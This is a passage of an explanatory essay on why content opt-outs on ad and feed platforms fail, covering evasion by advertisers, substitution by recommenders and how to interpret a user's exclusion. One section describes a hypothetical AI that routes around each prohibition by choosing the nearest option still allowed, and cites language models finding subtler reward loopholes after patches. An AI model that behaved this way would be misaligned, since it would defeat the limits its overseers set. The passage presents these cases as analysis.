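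Penalties also make evasion less worthwhile. Facebook caught about 22% of undeclared political ads. If an advertiser has a 78% chance of gaining 2, the attempt is worth 1.56 on average before penalties, so the penalty would have to be more than 7 for the advertiser to lose on average. An advertiser who can put the same ad back up the next day faces almost no penalty.

Evading an opt-out is usually less rewarding than evading a ban. If 2% of an ad's audience has opted out, disguising the ad regains only that 2%. But if those people are ten times as likely as everyone else to sign up with a sportsbook, they would account for about 17% of its new customers, so disguising the ad might be worth some effort.

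### How realistic is the model?

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian website, half of which were spam. They assumed that spammers could easily change some features, such as the number of words, but would lose more by changing others, such as web links and phone numbers. A spam message without its link, for example, may not bring in any money.

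Their classifier took these costs into account and beat a standard one, even when there was only a little gaming and their cost estimates were partly wrong. But the researchers simulated the gaming by calculating how spammers would respond under the model and changing the data to match, so the test doesn't show what real spammers would have done.

The mathematics also depends on a convenient kind of cost. Hardt and colleagues can find a nearly optimal classifier efficiently when costs are "separable":

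c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

Each item has one value as a starting point and another as a destination. The cost of changing one item into another depends only on the difference between the first item's starting value and the second item's destination value. For costs in general, even getting close to the best classifier is provably NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for large problems.

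*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic because they imply that, for any two items, changing one into the other is free in at least one direction. Either a casino ad could become a shoe ad at no cost, or a shoe ad could become a casino ad at no cost. A platform can drop this assumption and still use the basic rule that an item's author changes it when the gain exceeds the cost.

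*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) questions another assumption, that authors know exactly how the classifier works. Platforms usually keep this secret. But *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that authors try to get past a classifier even when they can't see it, and Hardt and colleagues note that outsiders can often learn how it works from its decisions. For example, an advertiser can run several versions of an ad and see which ones the classifier lets through.

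### Features that are expensive to fake

The spam experiment suggests that filters should rely on features an author can't change without losing what they wanted from the item. A sportsbook can easily change the words and pictures in its ad, but the page the ad opens, the way it takes payments and the licence it holds are harder to change because it needs them to take bets.

None of these features is enough on its own. An alibi brand's ad may lead to a real news site where nobody can place a bet, so checking the page would not reveal the link to gambling. Checking who owns the brand would work better, since the owner holds a gambling licence. For people who have opted out, a platform could count all of a licensed gambling company's ads as gambling, including its safer-gambling messages. This would hide some harmless ads, such as one for a casino's restaurant, but few people who opted out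 would miss them.

An illegal casino has no gambling licence, but it still has to take deposits. Prediction markets hold a different kind of licence and also take customers' money. A filter could therefore apply the gambling label if it finds either a gambling licence or a payment page where people stake money on an outcome.

The rule is less useful for political ads. Meta's automated review already covers the pages that ads open, according to *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025), but a political video can influence viewers in the feed without a click. The advertiser's identity is a better clue. Le Pochat and colleagues recommend that Facebook require candidates and parties to declare all their ads as political, so that it would not have to look for undeclared ads on their pages.

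It would not stop allied groups, or advertisers who start again under a new name. Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the "post-reality" and post-advertisement era* (2026) describes advertisers in Hungary who set up new Facebook pages purely to run ads. Pages are easy to open, so a platform shouldn't trust one just because it has no record of breaking the rules. Detecting copies of a video makes reposting it harder, but this helps less as AI makes new videos easier to produce.

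Eating disorder posts often don't advertise a product, so there may be no licence or payment page to check. People can change a post's hashtag in seconds, but they can't remove the thin bodies or tiny meals without losing what draws viewers. A filter for these posts has to detect what the video shows, and distinguish between showing a croissant and citing a figure of 1,800 calories.

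## How a recommender replaces excluded content with close substitutes

An opt-out can also fail when nobody has disguised any content. When a platform removes an item from someone's feed, it fills the gap with whatever that person seems most likely to engage with next. For someone with a long history of betting, the replacement will often closely resemble betting. This is substitution, in which the recommender itself replaces excluded items with the closest items still allowed.

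### What fills the gap

Suppose the platform has four ads it could show the person who had stopped gambling, and describes each with two numbers, one for its appeal to people who gamble and one for its connection with sport. The person's history gives them the values (0.9, 0.3) on the same two measures. X's method scores an ad by multiplying each of the person's values by the ad's matching value and adding the results. Leaving bids aside, the ad with the highest score wins. The contracts app, at (0.95, 0.5), scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.005.

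| Ad | Gambling appeal, sport | Before the opt-out | Sportsbook filtered out | Gambling interest also set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sportsbook | (1.0, 0.6) | 1.08 | – | – |
| Contracts app | (0.95, 0.5) | 1.005 | 1.005 | 0.15 |
| Recovery service | (0.7, 0) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Running shoes | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The filter correctly removes the sportsbook, which moves the contracts app into first place with 93% of the sportsbook's score. The opt-out changes the list of ads but not the platform's estimate of this person's interest in gambling, which is still 0.9.

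The platform could instead set the person's gambling estimate to zero. The shoes would then rank first at 0.27, but the recovery service would drop to 0. If there were room for two ads, the second would be the contracts app, which would still score 0.15 for its connection with sport.

A negative gambling number would push the app down further, but it would have to be below −0.6 before the app ranked under the recovery service. No value puts the recovery service first, because the number would have to be above 0.45 for the service to outrank the shoes and below −0.6 for it to outrank the app. People who gamble may respond both to offers to gamble and to offers of help, and one number can't distinguish the two. A third number, for whether an ad lets people stake money, would distinguish them. In a real system, though, a neural network learns hundreds of numbers from people's behaviour, and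 there may be no single number for gambling that an engineer could set to zero.

Users sometimes try to fix this themselves by showing more interest in other things. In this example, with the gambling number still at 0.9, the person's sport number would have to rise from 0.3 to more than 1.9 before the shoes ranked above the contracts app.

Substitution can also be self-reinforcing. Suppose the person watches the app's ad to the end, and the system moves their position halfway towards it, to (0.925, 0.4). The app's score then rises to about 1.08, the same as the sportsbook's score before the opt-out.

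The earlier formula therefore underestimates residual exposure. It counts the gambling items that the filter misses but not the new ones that the recommender shows in place of removed items. If a fifth of the items that replace Platform A's 25 removals are unlabelled gambling items, the person will see 20 gambling items instead of 15.

An auditor could detect substitution by counting how often content similar to what was excluded appears before and after an opt-out. The person should see about as many ads for the contracts app as before if it merely lacks a label, and more if the platform is substituting. Evidence from real platforms is less direct.

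### One woman's Facebook ads

The best-known case comes from Poland in 2021. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, studied the Facebook feed of a young mother it called Joanna, who had lost a parent to cancer and kept seeing ads about serious illness. Many were appeals for money to treat sick children. EDRi's *Algorithms of trauma* (2021) reports that the foundation analysed more than 2,000 ads over two months and found that about one in five concerned health. Facebook had also assigned Joanna 21 health-related interests, including "oncology" and "genetic disorder". Facebook has since changed its ad system.

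Joanna disabled these interests. Ads targeted using them disappeared, but Facebook inferred new interests, such as "Intensive Care Unit" and "Magnetic Resonance Imaging". When she asked for fewer parenting ads, their number fell and then rose again. After two months, she was seeing nearly as many disturbing ads as at the start, and none of the changes seemed to affect the ads about prenatal and infant health, which troubled her most.

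*Individual and Societal Effects of Ad Delivery Algorithms*, a set of slides by Sapiezynski, a researcher who worked on the case, gives figures for a broader group of ads that covers parenting and adult and infant health. These made up 38% of her ads at the start, 22% a week after she disabled the interests and 35% after a month. The settings seemed to have some effect, but the share regained 13 of the 16 percentage points it had lost.

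The slides also show how an ad could reach Joanna without using the disabled interests. At first, Facebook's explanation for an appeal on behalf of a boy with leukaemia listed interests in "Neoplasm" and "Leukemia", along with her gender and location. Later she got a similar appeal, and the explanation listed only that she was a woman in Poland. Facebook's delivery system may have selected her from that much larger audience, or a great many Polish women may have seen the ad.

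Joanna's feed shows that Facebook could infer a closely related interest after she disabled one, and that an unwanted ad could still reach her with no health interest in its targeting. It can't show how often this happens to other people or what caused the rebound. Charities may have bought more ads that month, or she may have kept reading about illness elsewhere, and there was no identical user with unchanged settings to compare her with. The randomized test of "See less" had the opposite weakness, with many people but few ads from each.

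Facebook later stopped advertisers from targeting people by sensitive categories such as health conditions. The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove “Sensitive” Ads. Here’s What It Left Behind* (2022) found that advertisers could still reach the same people through permitted categories that served as proxies for the forbidden ones. The advertisers, rather than a recommender, chose these substitutes, but the result was much the same.

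### The follow-up on suggested posts

In June and July 2023, the foundation and Sapiezynski ran a second study, this time of posts Facebook suggests from accounts a person doesn't follow. The participant, again called Joanna, had an anxiety disorder centred on her health. According to Panoptykon Foundation's *Martwisz się o zdrowie?* (2023) (Polish for "Are you worried about your health?"), Facebook showed her more than 2,500 suggested posts in under two months. Of these, 1,416 were about subjects she had described as toxic, an average of about 27 a day. One headline was about a 29-year-old whose back pain turned out to be inoperable lung cancer.

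For a week she clicked "I don't want to see this" on every post about death or illness. Then she stopped and waited for the feed to improve, but she says it didn't. Sometimes she got more than ten posts in a week about the same accident or murder.

Sapiezynski's explanation is that her record of activity still resembled those of people who engage with such posts. In the two-number example, she had removed individual items but stayed at (0.9, 0.3). The foundation adds that Facebook also treats clicking the button as engagement. Either explanation could be true, but the researchers were observing Facebook from outside and couldn't check. The press release also relies on Joanna's account of the week after she stopped clicking and gives no before-and-after counts, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

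### Ads with no particular target

Both studies suggest that the platform's predictions matter more than the advertiser's targeting. Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023), in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, tested this with many more people. They collected the ads that 132 Americans each saw on Facebook over three months, recorded how each ad was targeted, and sorted 32,587 of the ads by hand. They called an ad problematic if it was deceptive or clickbait, appeared to break Facebook's rules, or covered a sensitive subject such as loans, weight loss or gambling. Participants disliked these ads significantly more often than ordinary ones.

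Advertisers hadn't chosen an audience for 22% of the problematic ads, so every adult in the United States was eligible to see them. Facebook still showed these ads unevenly. Among the untargeted ads people saw, the problematic share was 7.7 percentage points higher for participants born before 1980 than for younger ones, and 5.9 points lower for women than for everyone else.

Advertisers' targeting can't explain those gaps, which leaves Facebook's delivery system, including its auction, as the source. Predictions about what people will click may be only part of the cause. If other advertisers bid more for younger users, for example, clickbait may win more of the cheaper auctions for older ones. The researchers found no significant gap for the group of untargeted ads that includes gambling and weight loss, so the result is weaker for the subjects people most want to exclude.

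Advertisers targeted only about 27% of all the ads by interest. An opt-out that just stops advertisers from targeting an interest, as Facebook's "See less" appears to do, would not change how the other 73% were targeted.

Advertisers of sensitive products other than financial ones also used "lookalike" audiences in as many as a quarter of their ads. The advertiser supplies a list of people, and Facebook finds others who resemble them. A sportsbook could supply its customer list without naming gambling as an interest, and someone who stopped betting last month would probably resemble those customers closely.

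Ali and colleagues didn't know which participants had changed their ad settings, and they didn't study people with addictions. They showed that Facebook can deliver unwanted ads unevenly without help from advertisers, but they didn't test what happens after a user opts out.

### TikTok topics that linger

TikTok's main feed usually has no advertiser to consider, so the recommender's role is easier to see. In 2025 The Washington Post analysed the viewing histories of nearly 900 American users, who had been shown 14.8 million videos in total. *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports the results.

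The Post sorted the videos into topics by the words spoken and shown in them. For each video, it counted how many of the previous 50 videos and how many of the next 50 were on the same topic. It then compared what happened after people watched at least 90% of a video with what happened after they skipped it. It took an average of 1.3 skips to undo the effect of watching one video in full for cats or politics, and 2.2 for mental health.

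Suppose a user watches one mental health video in full for every two they skip. If the averages apply to them, they will get more mental health videos over time, while the same habit with cat videos would lead to fewer cat videos. InsideHook's *Why Do Some TikTok Topics Linger Longer Than Others?* notes that skincare was also "stickier" than politics, so mental health isn't the only topic that lingers.

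Watching videos about romantic relationships, a neighbouring topic, also made people more likely to get videos about mental health. A person could skip every video about anxiety and still be shown more of them after watching one about a break-up, as we would expect from a system that recommends by similarity.

A TikTok spokesperson, Mahsau Cullinane, called the method incomplete and said it didn't reflect how the recommender works. The method does have a weakness, because the Post observed people's viewing rather than assigning them videos to watch or skip. Someone who watches a whole video about depression may also search for the subject that evening, and those searches could bring more videos about it. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who collaborated with the Post on related research, suggested that a topic may keep appearing because people want it only sometimes.

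The figures also measure skipping, a much weaker signal than an opt-out. TikTok's data files don't record when someone presses "Not interested", according to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025). One user the Post interviewed, Kailey Stephen-Lane, had pressed that button and said it no longer seemed to work. She has obsessive-compulsive disorder and took a break from TikTok because videos about her symptoms were making them worse. TikTok's "Manage Topics" menu lets people adjust 12 subjects, but mental health isn't one of them.

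Similar videos, about ADHD, led another user, Amy Russell, to a diagnosis and to treatment that changed her life. Afterwards she wanted fewer of them, but her history still reflected what she had wanted two years earlier. About one in 11 videos in her feed still concerned mental health.

### Blocking the words but not the weddings

For *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search* (2025), Vera and Ghosh interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users between December 2022 and February 2023 about content they had tried to get rid of. Nine relied on scrolling past it quickly, and two used TikTok's keyword filter.

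One of the two people was tired of wedding videos and blocked seven words: "marriage", "married", "engaged", "engagement", "wedding", "bride" and "bridesmaids". Videos with those words stopped appearing, but wedding videos with other hashtags kept coming. The person had expected TikTok to work out from the list what they didn't want, but the filter only matched words.

Blocking accounts had a similar weakness. A participant who disliked horror videos said each new one came from a different creator, so she would have had to block them all. Blocking channels on the automated YouTube accounts had the same problem.

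These creators weren't trying to evade a filter. A couple can post a video of their first dance without using the word "wedding", and TikTok can still recommend it because people who watched other wedding videos also watched this one. The interviews don't show whether such videos became more common after the filter removed the rest, so the filter may have just missed them, without the recommender substituting them for the excluded videos.

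Vera and Ghosh call the experience "algorithmic persistence" and say that 14 interviews are too few to establish it as a general phenomenon. They also recruited people who could describe content they were trying to avoid, so the sample probably included few people whose first attempt had worked. Still, one participant deleted TikTok after failing to get rid of videos about other people's perfect lives.

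### The nearest permitted option

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a more general version of this problem. If a system ranks option X highest and its programmers add a penalty that rules out X, the system's next choice may be the option most similar to X that doesn't trigger the penalty.

The page's example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. It plans to give them heroin, so the programmers penalise heroin, and it turns to cocaine. The programmers then penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and it looks for a new drug that isn't listed. When they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it considers paying people to administer them.

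The argument applies even if the system has no desire to get around its rules. In an earlier version of the page, kept in LessWrong's revision history, the AI has no hidden preference for the forbidden thing. The programmers have blocked its top choice, and its second choice happens to be the option most similar to it. The contracts app fits this description closely. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in language models trained on simulated regulations, where each patch sent the search towards subtler loopholes and the process never settled.

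A feed that maximises predicted engagement and then subtracts a list of excluded categories is built much like a system that maximises something and then rules out bad results with improvised penalties. In a comment on the Arbital page, a reader doubted that anyone would build such a system, because "that looks totally doomed".

The comparison partly fails because the AI in the example invents new plans, while a recommender can only choose among items that people have already made. If the platform labels the contracts app as gambling too, the next ad in line is for the recovery service, and the problem stops until someone submits another ad of the same kind. An ad platform can review every ad before running it, so it can keep a list of substitutes current far more easily than a programmer can foresee everything an inventive AI might try. Videos are harder to keep up with because there are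 so many.

Arbital's AI also grows more capable until its programmers can no longer change it, whereas a platform can change its recommender whenever it likes. Bad substitutions persist for more ordinary reasons: the company hasn't noticed them, can't easily detect them, or earns money from them.

Arbital assumes that nobody can fully specify what the AI should do, because human happiness is so hard to define. A former bettor wants to avoid something much narrower and will usually recognise it when they see it, so the platform can ask them.

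Arbital's proposed remedy is to list what the system may do instead of what it may not. This could work well for ads. A platform could show people who have opted out of gambling only ads from types of business it has checked, such as shoe shops and recovery services. Ads for the contracts app would not appear until a reviewer had considered it. Some harmless new products would wait as well, but few users would mind missing their ads. Users would lose far more with videos, because a feed limited to reviewed items would leave out most of what people post.

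*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests a different remedy. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, then a red one. Instead of collecting a rule for every colour, the robot should work out what the rules have in common and stop breaking vases. Similarly, a person who hides a sportsbook, a casino and then a prediction market has given the platform three examples of the same wish.

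## What an exclusion is meant to cover

A person who hides a sportsbook, a casino and a prediction market clearly wants to avoid more than those three companies. How much more depends on how the platform reads the request, and there are at least four ways to read it:

- the category reading, which covers whatever the platform's written definition puts in the category;
- the ordinary-meaning reading, which covers whatever most people would call by the word on the switch;
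- the purpose reading, which covers whatever the user wanted to avoid by opting out;
- the harm reading, which covers whatever would harm the user, whether or not they had it in mind.

The readings differ in who decides what an exclusion covers. The platform defines the category, while the ordinary meaning depends on how people use the term. Only the user knows the exclusion's purpose. Under the harm reading, someone has to judge what is bad for the user, possibly against the user's own opinion.

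### No vehicles in the park

Lawyers debated the letter and the purpose of rules long before ad opt-outs existed. Their best-known example comes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who in 1958 imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are debatable. Hart concluded that a general word has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". A judge can apply the rule to a car just by knowing what "vehicle" means, but has to consider what the rule ought to achieve when deciding whether it covers roller skates.

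Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the easy cases depend on purpose. Suppose some residents want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal as a memorial. A truck is a vehicle, but it is hard to believe anyone wrote the rule to keep out a memorial. Fuller argued that cars seem easy because every likely purpose of the rule, such as quiet or safe paths, requires keeping them out.

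Fuller then imagined a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the man with the blanket and freed the passenger would be unfaithful to the law. Fuller clearly thought not.

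The purpose of an opt-out can widen what it covers as well as narrow it. When a former bettor opts out of gambling ads, an ad for a recovery service is not what they wanted to avoid, even though it uses the word "gambling." The opt-out should, however, cover an app that sells contracts on match results, even if the app isn't labeled as gambling.

Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, defends the words. He thinks the sleeping passenger is a better example than the truck, since a truck on a pedestal may no longer count as a vehicle, while the passenger was asleep by any definition. He also points out that Fuller's truck is a puzzle only because words have a meaning apart from the purpose of a particular rule. If veterans had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought the rule applied. (A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each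 other's work, began Schauer's article convinced that Hart was right and finished it siding with Fuller.)

Schauer thinks the deeper question is whether a judge may depart from the words when they lead to a bad result. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case, a man had killed his grandfather, whose will named him as an heir. The words of the statute entitled him to the inheritance. Anyone who would refuse it to him simply because the result is abhorrent has gone beyond asking what the statute was for. The harm reading goes beyond an opt-out's purpose in the same way.

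Purpose is a better guide to an opt-out than to a statute for two reasons. First, a legislature has many members, who may have disagreed or died, so Fuller looked for the purpose a reasonable person would see in a law. An opt-out has one author, who still uses the app and can explain what they meant. Second, people need to know in advance what a law will punish, whereas hiding an ad from a user punishes no one.

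### Six hard cases

A man who stopped betting because he couldn't control it might opt out of gambling content, a woman who gave up drinking might opt out of alcohol, and a woman who lost a baby might opt out of parenting. In these examples, the opt-outs apply to posts as well as ads.

| Item | Category | Ordinary meaning | Purpose | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | Unclear | Probably hide | Hide | Hide |
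| Day-trading app | Show | Probably show | Depends on the user | Possibly hide |
| Alcohol-free beer from a beer brand | Possibly hide | Show | Depends on the user | Depends on the user |
| News about a betting scandal | Depends on the list | Hide | Probably show | Probably show |
| Gambling recovery service | Show | Unclear | Show | Show |
| Pregnancy-loss support | Depends on the list | Show | Probably show | Unclear |

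Courts still disagree about whether a prediction market's sports contracts are bets, but the man who stopped betting could lose the same $60 either way.

It is harder to tell whether the exclusion should cover a day-trading app, which lets people buy and sell shares many times a day. A platform would normally list it under finance, and people who talk about "gambling on the stock market" are mostly speaking loosely. The man may want to avoid the app if he used to bet for the excitement of quick wins and losses, but it may not interest him if he only ever bet on his football team.

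An advertising category for alcohol can include alcohol-free beer. Google's *Alcohol*, a page of rules for advertisers, covers drinks with no alcohol, mixers and home brewing kits. It doesn't state whether a user's limit on alcohol ads has the same scope. In at least one market, TikTok counts ads for alcohol-free drinks and any ad from an alcohol brand as alcohol advertising and doesn't allow them, though it may allow ads for corkscrews and wine glasses without alcohol branding.

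Even knowing why the woman gave up drinking might not settle this case. The familiar logo and a cold glass could make her want a real beer, or she could now be drinking the alcohol-free version instead.

An article about a footballer who bet on his own matches is about gambling in any ordinary sense. It doesn't fit any ad category, because it isn't selling anything, but it may fit a content category. A man who has stopped betting could well want to read it. But if the article quotes odds and links to a bookmaker, it starts to resemble an ad.

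The word "gambling" on the recovery service's switch could mean content that offers gambling or content that mentions it.

Whether a woman can avoid baby products and still see pregnancy-loss support depends heavily on which platform she uses. Google has one topic for "Pregnancy and parenting", so a broad filter might remove support along with strollers. Facebook users could hide ads about chocolate or wrestling but not pregnancy, according to a BBC investigation summarised in Newser's *She Lost Her Pregnancy, Says Meta Is Making It Worse* (2025). The article describes Hayley, who turned to online forums for support after losing her baby and was shown ads for maternity wear. She was looking for other people's accounts of loss and trying to avoid baby products.

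Other women want the reverse. The Los Angeles Times article *For pregnant women the internet can be a nightmare* (2022) describes a pregnant woman who pressed "Not interested" on alarming pregnancy videos. By her estimate, they still made up more than half of what TikTok showed her by her third trimester. Another woman kept getting YouTube videos about miscarriages. These women might be glad to see an ad for a stroller and upset by a post about losing a baby. If they and Hayley all chose "Pregnancy and parenting", the platform would get the same request from people who wanted nearly opposite things.

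The purpose and harm readings usually give the same result, but not always. Suppose someone excluded gambling because the ads were boring, and is also losing money by day-trading. Under the harm reading, the platform would hide ads for brokerages. Nothing in the request was about shares, so the platform would be making its own decision about the person's welfare rather than interpreting the opt-out.

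### The argument for going beyond the category

The case for the purpose reading has four premises:

1. The words a user chooses are evidence of what they want to avoid.
2. What they want to avoid includes other content that does the same thing to them.
3. A system can recognise that content with a tolerable number of mistakes.
4. The user can correct the mistakes.

If all four are true, a platform should extend an opt-out to content outside its literal category.

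The first premise is true but limited, because a person choosing from a menu of five topics picks the one closest to what they want to avoid. Suppose 100 people exclude gambling. Sixty are trying to stop, 25 are bored with the ads, and 15 object to gambling on principle. If 57, 20 and 13 of them, respectively, would also rather not see a prediction market, hiding it from everyone is right for 90 people. The platform doesn't need to know anyone's reason because, as in Fuller's example of the noisy car, the likely purposes support the same decision.

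A day-trading app might be unwelcome to 20 of the people who are trying to stop and to one person in each of the other groups, or 22 out of 100 in total. The platform can therefore infer much less from the word "gambling" about whether to hide the app.

In the second premise, "the same thing" could mean the same offer or the same effect. An offer is easier to check, because a reviewer can see whether an app lets people stake money on an outcome. But people usually opt out because of an effect, and an ad can have that effect without making the offer. In Torrance and colleagues' review, for example, branded safer-gambling messages increased viewers' urges to gamble.

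The Eating Disorders Coalition's *Public Comment Portal Submission for Eating Disorders Awareness Posts* (2025) describes a similar case, an ad for GLP-1 weight-loss drugs that appeared alongside posts about recovery. The ad showed a birthday cake and told "the girls" that they didn't need to be obese to start. A platform could reasonably classify it under medicines, but a person recovering from an eating disorder would have good reason not to want to see it.

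The best evidence that marketing has such effects comes from an experiment by Rockloff and colleagues, in which Australian bettors who unsubscribed from bookmakers' messages reported fewer harms. Just over half of the bettors were in the moderate-risk or problem range on a standard gambling questionnaire. The experiment supports taking gambling ads seriously, but because all the messages came from bookmakers, it doesn't show whether an ad for a prediction market or a brokerage affects a former bettor in the same way.

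### Can software recognise a purpose?

The third premise is the one that has changed most with language models. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested whether the models weigh a rule's words and purpose as people do. One of their examples is a restaurant with the rule "Dogs are forbidden", which the management introduced to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. Participants had to say whether each of four customers broke the rule:

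- Vicky, who brings a noisy dog, breaks both the words and the purpose.
- Louis, who has a disability and brings a well-behaved service dog, breaks only the words.
- Paula, who brings a squawking parrot, breaks only the purpose.
- Josh, who brings a friend to lunch, breaks neither.

The sportsbook, the recovery service, the contracts app and the running shoes fit the same pattern if we read the opt-out as covering any ad that mentions gambling.

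The researchers compared 115 people with four models on examples like this. Some examples were already online, where the models could have learned the expected answers, and others were new. Both words and purpose affected the judgements of the people and every model. The people and all four models gave the words slightly less weight in the new examples, which the researchers hadn't predicted. Across five experiments with 13 models, words and purpose still affected the models' judgements when the instructions and the rating scale changed.

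This is good evidence that a model can apply a purpose once someone has stated it. In the examples, the restaurant gives its reason, but an opt-out menu doesn't collect the user's. Answers from Claude 3 and GPT-4o, both fairly old models, also had only about half the spread of human answers. A filter built on one model might therefore give everyone the same confident answer about alcohol-free beer, even though users would disagree.

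How many mistakes are tolerable depends on what each one costs. Let p be the chance that the user doesn't want the item, s the cost of showing it to someone who doesn't want it, and h the cost of hiding it from someone who does. Hiding is better when:

p × s > (1 − p) × h, or p > h ÷ (s + h)

If showing an unwanted ad does a former bettor 5 units of harm and hiding a wanted one does 1, the platform should hide any ad with more than a 17% chance of being unwanted, including the day-trading app's at 22%. If wrongly hiding a recovery service's ad does 20 units of harm, the platform should hide it only if the chance that it's unwanted is above 80%. For someone who is merely bored with gambling ads, both mistakes might do 1 unit of harm. The threshold would then be 50%, and the platform should keep showing the day-trading ad.

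These numbers are invented, but no single level of caution would suit all three cases. The measured error rates of real filters also matter, and they depend on how the filter works.

The fourth premise is the weakest as platforms work today. Users can report a betting ad they see, but they can't report a recovery service's ad that was hidden from them. If the platform learns only from complaints, it will almost never find out when it hides an ad by mistake.

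### Hiding help and news

Over-blocking is a serious objection because the people who opt out are often those who most need help on the same subject. That help also tends to contain the same words and pictures as the content it warns about.

Meta made this mistake with two posts about eating disorders, described in *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts* (2025) by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. One was a personal account of recovery, which Meta removed more than two years after it appeared. In the other, a mental health professional advised people on how to talk to someone who looks underweight. Meta removed an image that told readers not to guess anyone's clothing size.

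Meta's automated systems had flagged both posts, and human reviewers confirmed the decisions. The reviewer of the advice post saw only that image. On appeal, one reviewer found each post acceptable. A second reviewer couldn't load the images, and Meta kept the posts down until the board took up the cases.

The Eating Disorders Coalition had urged Meta to use trained human reviewers, because automated systems confuse recovery posts with harmful ones. These cases suggest that a reviewer also needs the whole post and a working screen.

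Language models might extend opt-outs too far. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested five models as judges of 56 rules and found that most interpreted rules broadly by default. This tendency varied by rule, and most models read a rule against toxicity, racism and other harm narrowly. The rules weren't opt-outs, so a platform would have to test its own filter on each topic, including on items the filter should show.

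An exclusion should not exempt everything that offers help. The coalition quotes a person in recovery who found some accounts in the recovery community "incredibly unhelpful" because their owners posted pictures of themselves at their lowest weight. Another said that following recovery and body-positive pages led Instagram to suggest posts about dieting.

A platform could handle these differences by asking people about examples. After someone excludes gambling, it could describe six kinds of item, such as "an app for betting on elections", "news about match-fixing" and "help with a gambling problem", and ask which to hide. Six yes-or-no answers allow for 64 possible requests, compared with two for the present switch. Plain text descriptions are better than real ads, which would show people what they had asked not to see.

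Many users would skip the questions. For them, the platform could keep news and support visible and extend the opt-out only to offers, since wrongly hiding an offer usually does the user little harm.

### Who decides what is bad for a user?

Another objection is that extending an exclusion beyond what the user asked for is paternalistic. An adult who gives up sports betting may still want to trade shares every afternoon, and that is their own business. They may have thought carefully about where to draw the line. A company that moves it for their own good treats a limited request as permission to supervise them, and the same reasoning could justify hiding almost anything the company considers unhealthy.

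This objection defeats the harm reading as a way of interpreting opt-outs. It is weaker against the purpose reading, where the user's answer is final. If the man says he doesn't mind day-trading ads, the platform has misunderstood his purpose and should show them, even if an expert would advise against it. But the objection still counts against extending an opt-out without telling the user, because he can't disagree with a decision he doesn't know about.

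Platforms may also be wrong about what harms people. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a 2026 University of Warwick working paper by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, tested a filter that most people would expect to help. Volunteers in the United States installed a browser extension that worked on Facebook, X and Reddit. For a randomly chosen group, it hid posts and comments with a toxicity score above 0.33. The score predicts the share of human raters who would call a text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave a conversation.

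The filter worked as designed. Over six weeks, toxic content made up 7.75% of what the control group saw and 0.05% of what the filtered group saw. But the filtered group's mental health got worse compared with the control group's:

- An overall index of anxiety and depression symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations.
- Anxiety rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale, and depression by 1.0 point on a 27-point scale.
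- The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12.1 percentage points. Before the experiment, 31% of participants had such symptoms.

Losing posts in general doesn't seem to explain this. Half of the control group lost a similar share of posts chosen at random, and their symptoms didn't get significantly worse than those of people who lost nothing.

The researchers think that hiding toxic posts cut people off from others. An angry post from a cousin may be unpleasant to read, but reading it is also a way to keep up with the cousin. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, though that estimate comes only from the second of the study's two waves. The effect on symptoms was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from friends and other ordinary accounts, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit.

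### What the Warwick experiment means for chosen exclusions

The participants didn't choose this filter. The researchers assigned it at random and advertised the study only as a paid opportunity to improve people's experience of social media, without saying what the extension did. Someone who opts out has decided they would be better off without a particular kind of content and knows why it is missing, so the experiment can't show whether that person would feel lonelier.

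Toxicity is also a tone that appears in posts on every subject, including posts by friends and political allies. Gambling ads come from companies, and the extension left ads alone. The result is so a poor guide to the effects of hiding a sportsbook's ad. It is a better guide to an opt-out that removes friends' posts, such as a bereaved parent's exclusion of baby photos, which might relieve her or might make her lose touch with her sister.

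The evidence has limits even for filters that nobody chose. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, 664 completed the six-week survey and used the extension enough to be counted. People dropped out at similar rates with and without the filter, which makes the comparison fairer, but those who stayed may differ from most users. The extension worked only on desktop computers. Symptoms were still worse at a 12-week follow-up, but that estimate was less precise.

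Rockloff and colleagues found benefits in an experiment that is closer to a chosen exclusion, because every bettor had agreed in principle to opt out. But the experiment did not involve removing friends' posts. A better test would recruit people who had asked for a filter, switch it on at once for a random half, and make the other half wait six weeks.

In the Warwick experiment, hidden posts left no gap on Facebook, X or Reddit because the remaining posts moved up to fill the space. When the researchers asked people whether their experience of social media had changed, the filtered group reported no more change than the control group. People who had chosen a filter would know it was on, but they probably wouldn't notice which posts it had removed, so they might have trouble correcting its mistakes.

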